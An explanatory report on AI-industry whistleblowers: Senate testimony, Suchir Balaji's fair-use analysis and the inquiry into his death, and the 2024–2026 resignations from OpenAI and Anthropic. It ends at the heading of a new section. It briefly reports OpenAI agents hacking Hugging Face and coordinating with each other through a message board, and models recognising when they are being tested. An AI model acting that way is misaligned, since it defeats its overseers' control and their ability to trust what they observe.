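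Mitchell criticized how technology companies reward their staff. At Google, she wrote, promotions and pay rises pushed people to launch as much as possible. An employee who prevents a scandal has nothing to put in a performance review, since "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". As a result, she argued, people who work on safety rise more slowly and rarely become senior enough to change how the company operates. Mitchell responded at Google by turning safety work into something employees could launch. She and her colleagues created model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

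Harris had heard the same thing at Facebook, where an acquaintance told him that his work on election integrity sounded interesting but that such teams could never show impact. Others had been asked to prove that they had reduced public relations emergencies. Saunders said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date before working out how much safety testing would fit. None of them produced promotion records or schedules, but three people from three companies gave compatible accounts, which makes this better supported than most of what the senators heard.

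Much of Mitchell's written statement was about measurement. She explained that a single accuracy score can hide the failure that matters most. For example, a hospital that wants to avoid missing cancer in women should look at the results for women separately, and at how many real cancers the system finds, instead of the share of all its answers that were right.

Mitchell also complained that developers did not study how training data affects a model's behaviour. She compared this to baking without a recipe or any idea of what eggs do. She had learned the danger in 2015, when she showed an image-captioning system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot. The fire had injured dozens of people, but the system generated a caption calling the scene great. It had been trained on photographs accompanied mostly by cheerful text.

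She proposed training models on carefully varied data, at gradually increasing sizes, to learn which content leads to which behaviour. She thought this could help developers predict even catastrophic behaviour, which she considered most likely where the data contained something similar. But current agents also learn by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. The agents that hacked Hugging Face set up a message board to coordinate with one another, and developers might not have been able to predict this from the training text alone. Nobody knows whether her experiments would have given some warning.

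Her claim that "general purpose" AI is a myth has held up less well. She meant partly that people who call a system general have not said which tasks it can do, which remains a useful warning against careless testing. But she also suggested building separate models for specific tasks. The industry has instead built single models that can write software, solve research mathematics and answer medical questions, and sells them for all three uses.

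### David Evan Harris on promises and staffing

Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he wrote that neither team still existed. He told Blumenthal that trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful content and abuse, had shrunk across the industry.

Harris's central argument was that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth", because a company that restrains itself loses business to one that doesn't. In 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos to make time on its platforms "time well spent". Users turned to TikTok instead, and Facebook was soon promoting short videos to win them back. Harris described a joke he knew from at least two of the biggest companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats the slowest runner, so each company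 only has to do slightly better than the worst one.

The TikTok story shows that companies can lose out to competitors when they show restraint, but it is a single example, and Harris's own testimony complicates it. When Blumenthal asked whether every company had cut its safety staff, Harris named one exception, TikTok, which had hired many of the people the others let go.

Harris called the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023 a positive step but saw "very little clear progress" on them. In a later account of its commitments, OpenAI (2025) noted that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Senator Alex Padilla asked about another voluntary arrangement, under which OpenAI and Anthropic had just agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Toner and Mitchell welcomed it, though Toner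 said its value would depend on timing and access. The institute, since renamed CAISI, later found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on.

Voluntary scrutiny sometimes works, so "myth" is too strong. But a company that invites outsiders in can also decide how much they see. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, data on only one week of the Hugging Face operation. That restriction is much closer to what Harris worried about.

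He also warned the senators that chief executives who call for regulation often oppose specific proposals. In California he had watched lobbyists persuade legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which made a requirement optional. Altman's Senate appearances fit this pattern to some extent. In 2023 he proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned in May 2025 for a hearing about beating China, he emphasised American leadership.

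Harris had helped write two California bills against deceptive election deepfakes, and he recommended them to Congress as models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing, but a federal judge struck them down the following August.

The panel's only real disagreement was about images of child abuse. Stanford researchers had found such images in data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator. Harris said that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, still hosted versions of the model. Mitchell, who was appearing in a personal capacity, said she had not known this and would like to follow up. She added that searching a data set for illegal images may itself be illegal. Hawley had introduced the witnesses as having less financial interest than the executives, which was fair, but they had employers and causes of their own.

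### What the witnesses wanted and what followed

The four had very different worries but made similar proposals. They all wanted companies to disclose more about their systems and broadly supported outside testing or audits. Harris put most weight on making developers legally liable for harm and on marking AI-generated content so that people could identify it. Toner wanted the government to fund research on measuring AI and to hire more experts. She told Padilla that she knew people who were eager to work for the government but found its hiring process "impossible". Harris and Mitchell argued that much the same measures would help with both today's harms and more speculative ones.

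Saunders, Toner and Mitchell testified about whistleblower protection. Saunders said OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement had also barred departing employees from telling anyone they had signed it. He wanted the law to protect people who reported serious risks to society, even when no one had broken a law, and to give insiders a contact in government who understood the subject. Toner agreed that existing protections might not help much where so little regulation applied. Mitchell described speaking out as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". In her written statement, she called current protections "virtually meaningless" because a company can fire an at-will employee and give another reason.

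Congress did not enact the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers followed in 2025, and in September 2026 Blumenthal was still arguing for mandatory independent audits, under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, under pressure from lawmakers, told them it would monitor its agents more closely and build "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. OpenAI was responding to the hack, and nothing connects its promises to the testimony two years earlier.

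None of the three companies appears to have answered the witnesses point by point or taken action against them. The witnesses had already left, so the companies could not fire them, and suing over Senate testimony would have drawn far more attention to the allegations. Saunders also had some protection that employees who left earlier had lacked, because six weeks before the hearing Kwon had repeated to senators OpenAI's promise not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements.

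## What did Suchir Balaji argue about copyright, and what is known about his death?

Suchir Balaji helped collect the text OpenAI used to train its models. He left the company in August 2024 and publicly accused it of breaking copyright law that October. He revealed almost nothing secret and explained his reasoning in an essay that anyone could check. Judges have since rejected some of his arguments and disagreed about others. Balaji died in November 2024, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide and the police closed the case, but his parents dispute the ruling.

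### From collecting data to leaving OpenAI

OpenAI was Balaji's first employer after university. He spent nearly four years there, gathering and organising internet data and helping to develop GPT-4. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of his New York Times interview, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024), he assumed at the time that the company could use anything on the internet. He told the Times, "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data" (quoted in Dupré, *OpenAI Whistleblower Disgusted That His Job Was to Vacuum Up Copyrighted Data*).

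He began to doubt this after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company was now selling a product that he believed took business from the people and websites whose work had gone into it. In *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025), friends said he also thought OpenAI cared too much about selling software and too little about research. He joked that AGI stood for "adjusted gross income". His friends did not recall him mentioning copyright, and there is no public sign that he raised it with managers.

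The Times published the interview on 23 October 2024, and Balaji posted his essay the same day. The newspaper had been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles since December 2023, so it had a stake in his claims. Balaji also wanted new rules for the whole industry, telling the Times that "the only way out of all this is regulation," according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law*.

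Garfinkle and Schwartz point out that Balaji revealed nothing new about OpenAI, and that some people therefore object to calling him a whistleblower. He accused the company of breaking the law, but he relied on published evidence and went to a newspaper and the public instead of a government agency. This was closer to dissent than to disclosure. He seems to have agreed, since he told his worried mother, "it's just my opinion." His remark about training on any data is a partial exception because it bears on what OpenAI's staff believed about the law. Those beliefs could matter in the Times's case, since courts can award higher damages when a company infringes copyright wilfully.

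### Market harm and substitution

US law allows people to copy protected works without permission if the copying is "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it is copied, and the effect on its market. OpenAI needs this defence because training involves making complete copies, even if the finished model rarely reproduces them.

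In *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024), Balaji started with the effect on the market for the copied work, which he considered one of the two most important fair use factors. He could not measure the harm directly because OpenAI had not published its training data, so he cited a study of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. After the release of ChatGPT, traffic fell by about 12% and people posted fewer questions. The average questioner's account was older, which suggested that newcomers were staying away. He also cited a 40% drop in the shares of Chegg, a homework-help company, after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

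Balaji acknowledged that the study found no similar decline on Reddit. That makes it less likely that people were simply tiring of online forums. However, when a website loses visitors to ChatGPT, OpenAI's copying of its pages may not be the reason. A chatbot trained only on licensed programming manuals might have drawn away many of the same people. Balaji said he was not claiming that OpenAI had trained on either site.

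His other evidence of harm was that OpenAI and Google were already paying Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and others for data. He argued that if a market for licences exists, a company that trains without a licence deprives the owner of a fee. This argument is partly circular, because an owner is entitled to the fee only if training without permission is unlawful. A company may also buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit or to get the data in a convenient form.

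Balaji considered the purpose of a use by distinguishing copying that replaces a work from copying that does something else with it. A critic who quotes a novel in a bad review may hurt its sales, but the review doesn't replace the novel. Balaji drew this distinction from *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a biography of George Washington, and from the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Under the 2023 ruling, a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is likely to count against fair use.

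Balaji gave the example of a programmer who wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. The programmer can ask ChatGPT instead of looking on Stack Overflow, and either answer serves the same purpose even though the wording differs. He thought substitution was a matter of degree, since a general explanation of how computers store decimals would also answer the question for a reader willing to work it out.

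The Stack Overflow example shows how a website loses business more clearly than it shows copyright infringement. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so anyone may read an answer about decimals and explain it in their own words. Balaji's argument would be stronger for novels or illustrations, where readers pay largely for the expression.

Balaji spent little time on the nature of the original works. He wrote that this factor was unlikely to help OpenAI much because most text on the internet has at least some copyright protection.

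### How much of an answer comes from the training data?

The remaining fair use factor is how much of the original work OpenAI used. The answer is all of it if you count what OpenAI fed into the model, but almost none if you count only what the model repeats. Balaji thought the count based on repetition was too generous to OpenAI, because copyright protects an author's creative choices and changing a few words does not make a copy lawful. He therefore tried to measure how much information passes from the training data into ChatGPT's answers.

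He used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. One bit of entropy corresponds to one choice between two equally likely options. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. Let X be the training data and Y the model's output. The information they share is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

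where H(Y) is the entropy of outputs across all the data sets a developer might have used, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the developer has trained the model on one of them. Balaji divided the shared information by H(X), the entropy of the training data, to get a relative share.

H(Y) is practically impossible to calculate, so he assumed that it was at least as large as H(X). The relative share is then at least

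1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

The less random a model's answers are, the higher this share is. Suppose English has a true entropy of 0.95 bits per character, the midpoint of Shannon's range. If ChatGPT writes an answer with an entropy of 0.26 bits per character, the share is 1 − 0.26/0.95, or about 73%. At 0.06 bits, it is about 94%. Balaji estimated a share of 73–94% for a handful of ChatGPT answers.

To show what happens as a model memorises text, Balaji also trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on part of Shakespeare's works. After training on each passage once, the model wrote novel but incoherent lines. After five repetitions it mixed memorised lines with new ones, and after ten it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*. The experiment supports his claim that a model can draw heavily on a text without copying it outright.

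The percentages are much weaker evidence, mainly because the formula counts information of every kind, including facts that nobody owns. If a user asks for the capital of France, a good model will answer "Paris" almost every time. The entropy is close to zero, so the formula attributes nearly all of the answer to the training data, even though the model has taken nobody's creative work. The exact entropy of English matters less, since using Shannon's lowest figure for the same two answers would still give 57–90%.

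The assumption about H(Y) may also fail for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains it further using people's ratings of its answers, which makes its style more uniform, so some of its predictability may come from those ratings and not from the original texts. Balaji admitted that this could make his estimate too high.

Because Balaji compared entropy per character, his percentage describes how much of a short answer derives from the training data as a whole. A court instead asks how much of a particular author's work the defendant used. An answer could derive almost entirely from the training data and still contain a negligible amount from each of a million authors. Balaji called his analysis "pretty rough" and concluded only that the amount was not trivial.

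### What lawyers and OpenAI said

Two intellectual property lawyers who spoke to Garfinkle and Schwartz were unimpressed by Balaji's analysis. One, who asked not to be named, said it "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". The other, Bradley Hulbert, said it read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer". Neither quotation identifies a specific mistake, but the lawyers probably had in mind Balaji's tendency to treat useful information as if it were protected expression. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, also disagreed with him in the Times article. Hulbert told the Times that Congress should step in, so he at least shared Balaji's view that the existing rules were inadequate.

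OpenAI did not reply to the essay in detail. It told the Times that it trained its models on publicly available data, and that fair use, similar principles and long-standing legal precedents allowed this. It had taken the same position in court.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether training is fair use. Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, argues that it generally is, because a developer uses the works to build a model, not to communicate the authors' expression. This holds only if the model does not pass that expression on to new readers. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, rejects the industry's defence, including its claim that a model learns only information that copyright does not protect. Balaji's calculation addressed this disagreement but could not settle it.

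### Which of his arguments have judges accepted?

In 2025, three US trial judges ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. In February, Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a competing legal search tool that was not generative AI. In June, William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use, and two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. Lee (2025), a law professor, discussed the two June decisions in Senate testimony and said federal judges disagreed sharply on the question. He has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

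The June rulings went against Balaji's argument about purpose. Both judges found that training a language model was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The judges compared the purpose of reading a book with that of building a model, whereas Balaji compared what ChatGPT gives its users with what the original gives its readers. *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025), a post on the copyright law blog Copyhype, is closer to Balaji's view. It argues that a new technology can transform society without being transformative in the legal sense, which requires a use that relates back to the original work. Bibas did find that Ross had the same purpose as Westlaw, but Ross was building a direct competitor.

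The judges disagreed about market harm. Authors had complained to Alsup that language models would produce a flood of competing books. He compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because a model can produce vastly more text than a class of children. He reasoned that such "market dilution" could defeat a fair use defence even if no output copied a book.

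Chhabria's theory closely resembles Balaji's argument, made eight months earlier, that answers can differ from the original and still replace it. Meta won largely because the writers suing it had produced no meaningful evidence of dilution. Balaji's figures for Stack Overflow were an attempt at that kind of evidence, though for a very different type of writing.

Judges have been less receptive to his point about lost licence fees. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to, and Chhabria objected that the argument is circular.

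On the amount taken, both June rulings accepted the copying of whole books because it served the purpose of training. The judges also gave weight to how little of the text reached users. In Meta's case, tests could not extract more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. None of the three judges tried to measure information as Balaji did, so the most original part of his essay had no visible influence on these rulings.

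The largest payment was over pirated copies, an issue that Balaji did not discuss. Alsup held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books, whatever it later did with them. Facing a trial over those copies, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement sets no precedent and does not establish that training itself is unlawful.

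### The case against OpenAI

The lawsuit in which Balaji might have given evidence is still undecided. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule on central questions without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had taken, while OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000.

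OpenAI made a similar argument against book authors. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026), it said that at most 0.00007% of conversations had reproduced text from their books, usually a few dozen words. These figures matter to the case but do not address Balaji's argument. He acknowledged at the start of his essay that models rarely produce anything very similar to their training data, but he worried about answers that replace the original without repeating it.

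The US government supports OpenAI's fair use defence in the New York Times copyright case. It told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organisations replied in October that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to be free to copy entire articles, Law360 reported in *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

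On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs in its favour. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI mentioned none supporting the publishers. Several of the briefs attack the theory of market dilution, the part of Balaji's argument that has received the most sympathy from a judge in a generative AI case. OpenAI also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT is probably fair use, but does not think the same of the chatbot fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Balaji's essay dealt with training and did not consider this practice separately. Stein had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026.

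### Balaji's death and the official findings

On 18 November 2024, the Times's lawyers asked the court to add Balaji and three other people as "custodians", whose files the parties search for evidence. Legal Dive reported that the lawyers expected him to have "unique and relevant documents" on matters including whether OpenAI had infringed copyright wilfully. They had already asked for eight other current or former employees, including Ilya Sutskever. The filing was about documents, though some news reports call Balaji a key witness. He had said separately that he would testify. Hulbert thought the Times would probably have used such testimony "for color".

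Balaji's parents last heard from him on 22 November. On 26 November his mother reported him missing, and San Francisco police found him dead in his apartment. The medical examiner's office initially ruled the death a suicide.

The examiner's office released its full report on 14 February 2025, with a joint letter from the examiner and the police. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) describe both in *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide*. The examiner found no evidence for any explanation other than suicide. The police, who had made their own inquiries, wrote that there was "insufficient evidence" of a homicide, and the authorities closed the case.

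Investigators found the only door deadbolted and no sign of a break-in. Security footage and electronic key records also showed that nobody else had entered the apartment during the period in which Balaji died, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower's Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025). The agreement between these separate kinds of evidence strongly supports the official conclusion that he was alone. No official finding links his death to his interview, his essay or the lawsuit.

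His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, believe that someone killed him and say that officials decided too quickly that it was suicide. According to their lawyers, a representative of the medical examiner told Ramarao it was suicide 40 minutes after the police found the body, and nobody questioned her about her son even after she said he had spoken out against OpenAI. The family's lawyer, Kevin Rooney, also complained that the city had called the investigation closed without issuing a report and had then said it could not issue one because the investigation was open. KQED's *OpenAI Whistleblower's Parents Sue San Francisco* reports this as one reason the parents sued on 31 January 2025 to obtain the records. The city published its findings two weeks later.

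The complaint about communication seems fair, but it is not evidence of a killing. The parents also paid for a private autopsy. According to their lawsuit, the pathologist considered some physical findings unusual for a suicide, but a lawyer for the family said he would not describe the autopsy as conclusive proof of murder. A second expert they consulted raised more questions after studying photographs, but he had not visited the apartment. The parents have pointed out that their son left no note, but many people who die by suicide do not leave one. The official investigators had access to more evidence than either private expert, and the private findings, as publicly described, do not outweigh theirs.

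OpenAI said it was heartbroken and had offered to help the police. Soon after the death, Ramarao told reporters that she was not "pointing fingers" at the company. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company and was in a long dispute with OpenAI, wrote that the death did not seem like a suicide. In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Sam Altman in an interview that he thought Balaji had been murdered. Altman replied that he had read as much as he could about the case and that it looked to him like suicide. Musk then spread the claim again. Fortune's *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (2025) rejects it, and neither Musk nor Carlson is known to have produced evidence that overturns the official findings.

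The suicide ruling still stood in May 2026, when Wang (2026) interviewed Balaji's parents for *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*. They had hired a former FBI agent to investigate and said new findings were still emerging. Their immediate aim was to have the official manner of death changed from suicide to undetermined. They had also set up a foundation in their son's name and planned to spend time in Washington asking for stronger protection for whistleblowers and court witnesses.

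## What followed when researchers resigned and said why?

Since 2024, several researchers have left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly explained why. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had by far the largest audience. His first post on X had more than 100 million views within a day, Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed with Coxon, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the risks Coxon described.

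### What resigning protects

Insiders who resign before speaking publicly cannot be dismissed for it, and they can choose the date and wording of their statement. Other people are also more likely to believe them, since few give up a well-paid job for a view they do not hold. Although resigning is evidence that they are sincere, it is not evidence that their concerns are correct.

Former employees can still lose a lot. Confidentiality agreements normally continue after the job ends, so a company can sue over a leaked test result. This gives people who resign a reason to offer opinions instead of evidence. They lose their unvested equity, and the company may try to attach conditions to the equity that has vested. Future employers can also read what they said. They lose access to the systems they are warning about, so their inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

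### Leike, Kokotajlo, Hitzig and Sharma

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and posted on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team lacked computing power, but he published no internal documents. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had more to do. Anthropic hired Leike the same month to continue similar research.

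Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused the non-disparagement clause, which put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk but left him free to talk about the terms. OpenAI later promised not to enforce them, which removed the threat to his shares. He signed the "right to warn" letter that June and now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

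In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI, which had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand". She did not object to all advertising. She was mostly predicting future harm, but she thought OpenAI might already be weakening its principles to keep users engaged. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig already held a research fellowship at Harvard when she resigned.

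Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter the same week. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, but he gave no specific example from Anthropic, so nobody could check or answer the claim. He planned to return to Britain and study poetry.

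### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text before developers adapt it for particular uses. In seven posts he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

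Coxon's most quoted claim was that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that executives and senior researchers softened this for the press but expressed fear in private. He thought that people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to develop the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo quotes a later post in which Coxon suggested that a solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

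Coxon's thread was mostly dissent, since he did not describe a failed test, a hidden incident or a broken law. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but as Stanciuc points out, he did not call it fake. He came closest to a disclosure when he described what executives said in private, but he named nobody. This was not entirely new, since Helen Toner had told the Senate two years earlier that many people inside these companies thought AGI could be extremely dangerous.

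The next day Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models were getting harder to monitor, and that it was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that they recognised when they were being tested.

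His remark about Anthropic seems to conflict with his accusation that the company was not acting responsibly, unless he considers the race itself irresponsible no matter how carefully each company tests its models. But people who read only the posts could easily have thought he had witnessed something worse.

### Why so many people saw it

*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, says the posts reached over 100 million people overnight. This probably overstates the audience, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September. For comparison, paddo gives about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's.

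In paddo's view, Coxon's posts spread because colleagues who still worked at the companies publicly agreed with him. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, gives more weight to the timing. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face and AI had produced major results in mathematics, so more people outside the industry were paying attention. The timing would help explain why Sharma's letter reached so few people seven months earlier, though it was also much vaguer than Coxon's posts.

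Coxon had prepared the announcement. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, which paddo says appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Joe Rogan's podcast interview with Kokotajlo came out the same day. Some critics saw a coordinated campaign. In Interconnects' view, Coxon probably asked safety groups to share his posts, which is normal practice, and nobody expected them to spread so far. This preparation doesn't make his claims less likely to be true.

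### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This partly answers sceptics who, as Fortune (2026) reported, regard talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful.

Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so in theory he could profit from damaging Anthropic, its main competitor. But he criticised both companies while they were preparing to sell shares to the public, so his posts may have put the value of his own holding at some risk. It is unclear how much his Anthropic equity would have been worth.

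Some critics say he was at Anthropic for only six weeks, and paddo cites a report that he joined in July. Four months fits better with the vesting date he gave Axios. Either way, he spent most of the three years at OpenAI rather than Anthropic. He also worked on making models more capable, not on safety, so he may not have seen everything the safety teams did.

### Agreement from inside Anthropic

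Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", according to paddo.

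These replies support Coxon's claim about what people building AI believe, but they do not prove that the belief is right. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate covering ten years, while Coxon wrote about the four or so left in the decade. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is stronger evidence, because he leads the research that would have to produce one. The admission arguably revealed more about the company than anything in Coxon's posts. Hubinger made it without resigning, and four weeks later press reports still described him as an Anthropic researcher.

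Anthropic's official statement mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had raised the same concern about AI that improves itself, including at Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon was open to a temporary ban.

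Amodei's agreement was, in paddo's view, a way of keeping control over what happened next. Amodei may also sincerely believe that less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic stopped, an argument Coxon had described and rejected. Whatever his motive, his agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric but did not commit Anthropic to what Coxon had asked for.

### The critics

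Coxon's timeline depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI, so progress speeds up. Interconnects doubts that the speedup will be so dramatic. It argues that AI is superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but remains weak at intuition and other kinds of reasoning, and that companies still need people to build models and allocate resources. It dismisses complete extinction as too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously. It considers Coxon sincere but suspects that people at AI companies, especially Anthropic, reinforce one another's extreme views.

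One reader replied that the Hugging Face hack had shown a serious loss of control without any recursive self-improvement. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks only future systems are dangerous, but it does not show that such failures will lead to extinction, or that extinction could happen by 2030. Interconnects also concedes that many of the researchers it criticises have repeatedly been right about how fast AI would improve.

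Other critics objected to the effect of such warnings. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei on 5 October to complain of his "alarmist approach". Moreno cited Coxon and Hubinger but mainly criticised Amodei. He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might kill them. This is a fair question about the company's conduct, but it doesn't bear on how dangerous the technology is.

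Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but only governments could impose one, which left ordinary readers little to act on. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asked whether he could have done more good by staying. As a new pretraining researcher, he probably had little power to slow the company down. Still, Hubinger's reply shows that at least some employees could speak bluntly in public and keep their jobs.

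Some people attacked Coxon personally, using details of his account and private life, according to Interconnects. Neither company is known to have taken action against him.

### The reaction in Congress

Lawmakers responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Most of those who called for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

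In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) described several other proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. However, the senior Democrat on one committee said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

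Much of this work had begun before Coxon resigned. Lieu's bill already existed, Thune had said in July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while", and paddo writes that Sanders was already drafting his. Coxon's posts seem mainly to have given lawmakers an occasion to promote ideas they already had.

Congress also had little time. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Josh Hawley had no timetable for a vote. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on 23 September. Their bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept.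 of AI* (2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement in late September under which companies would take voluntary steps.

### The New York City Council hearing

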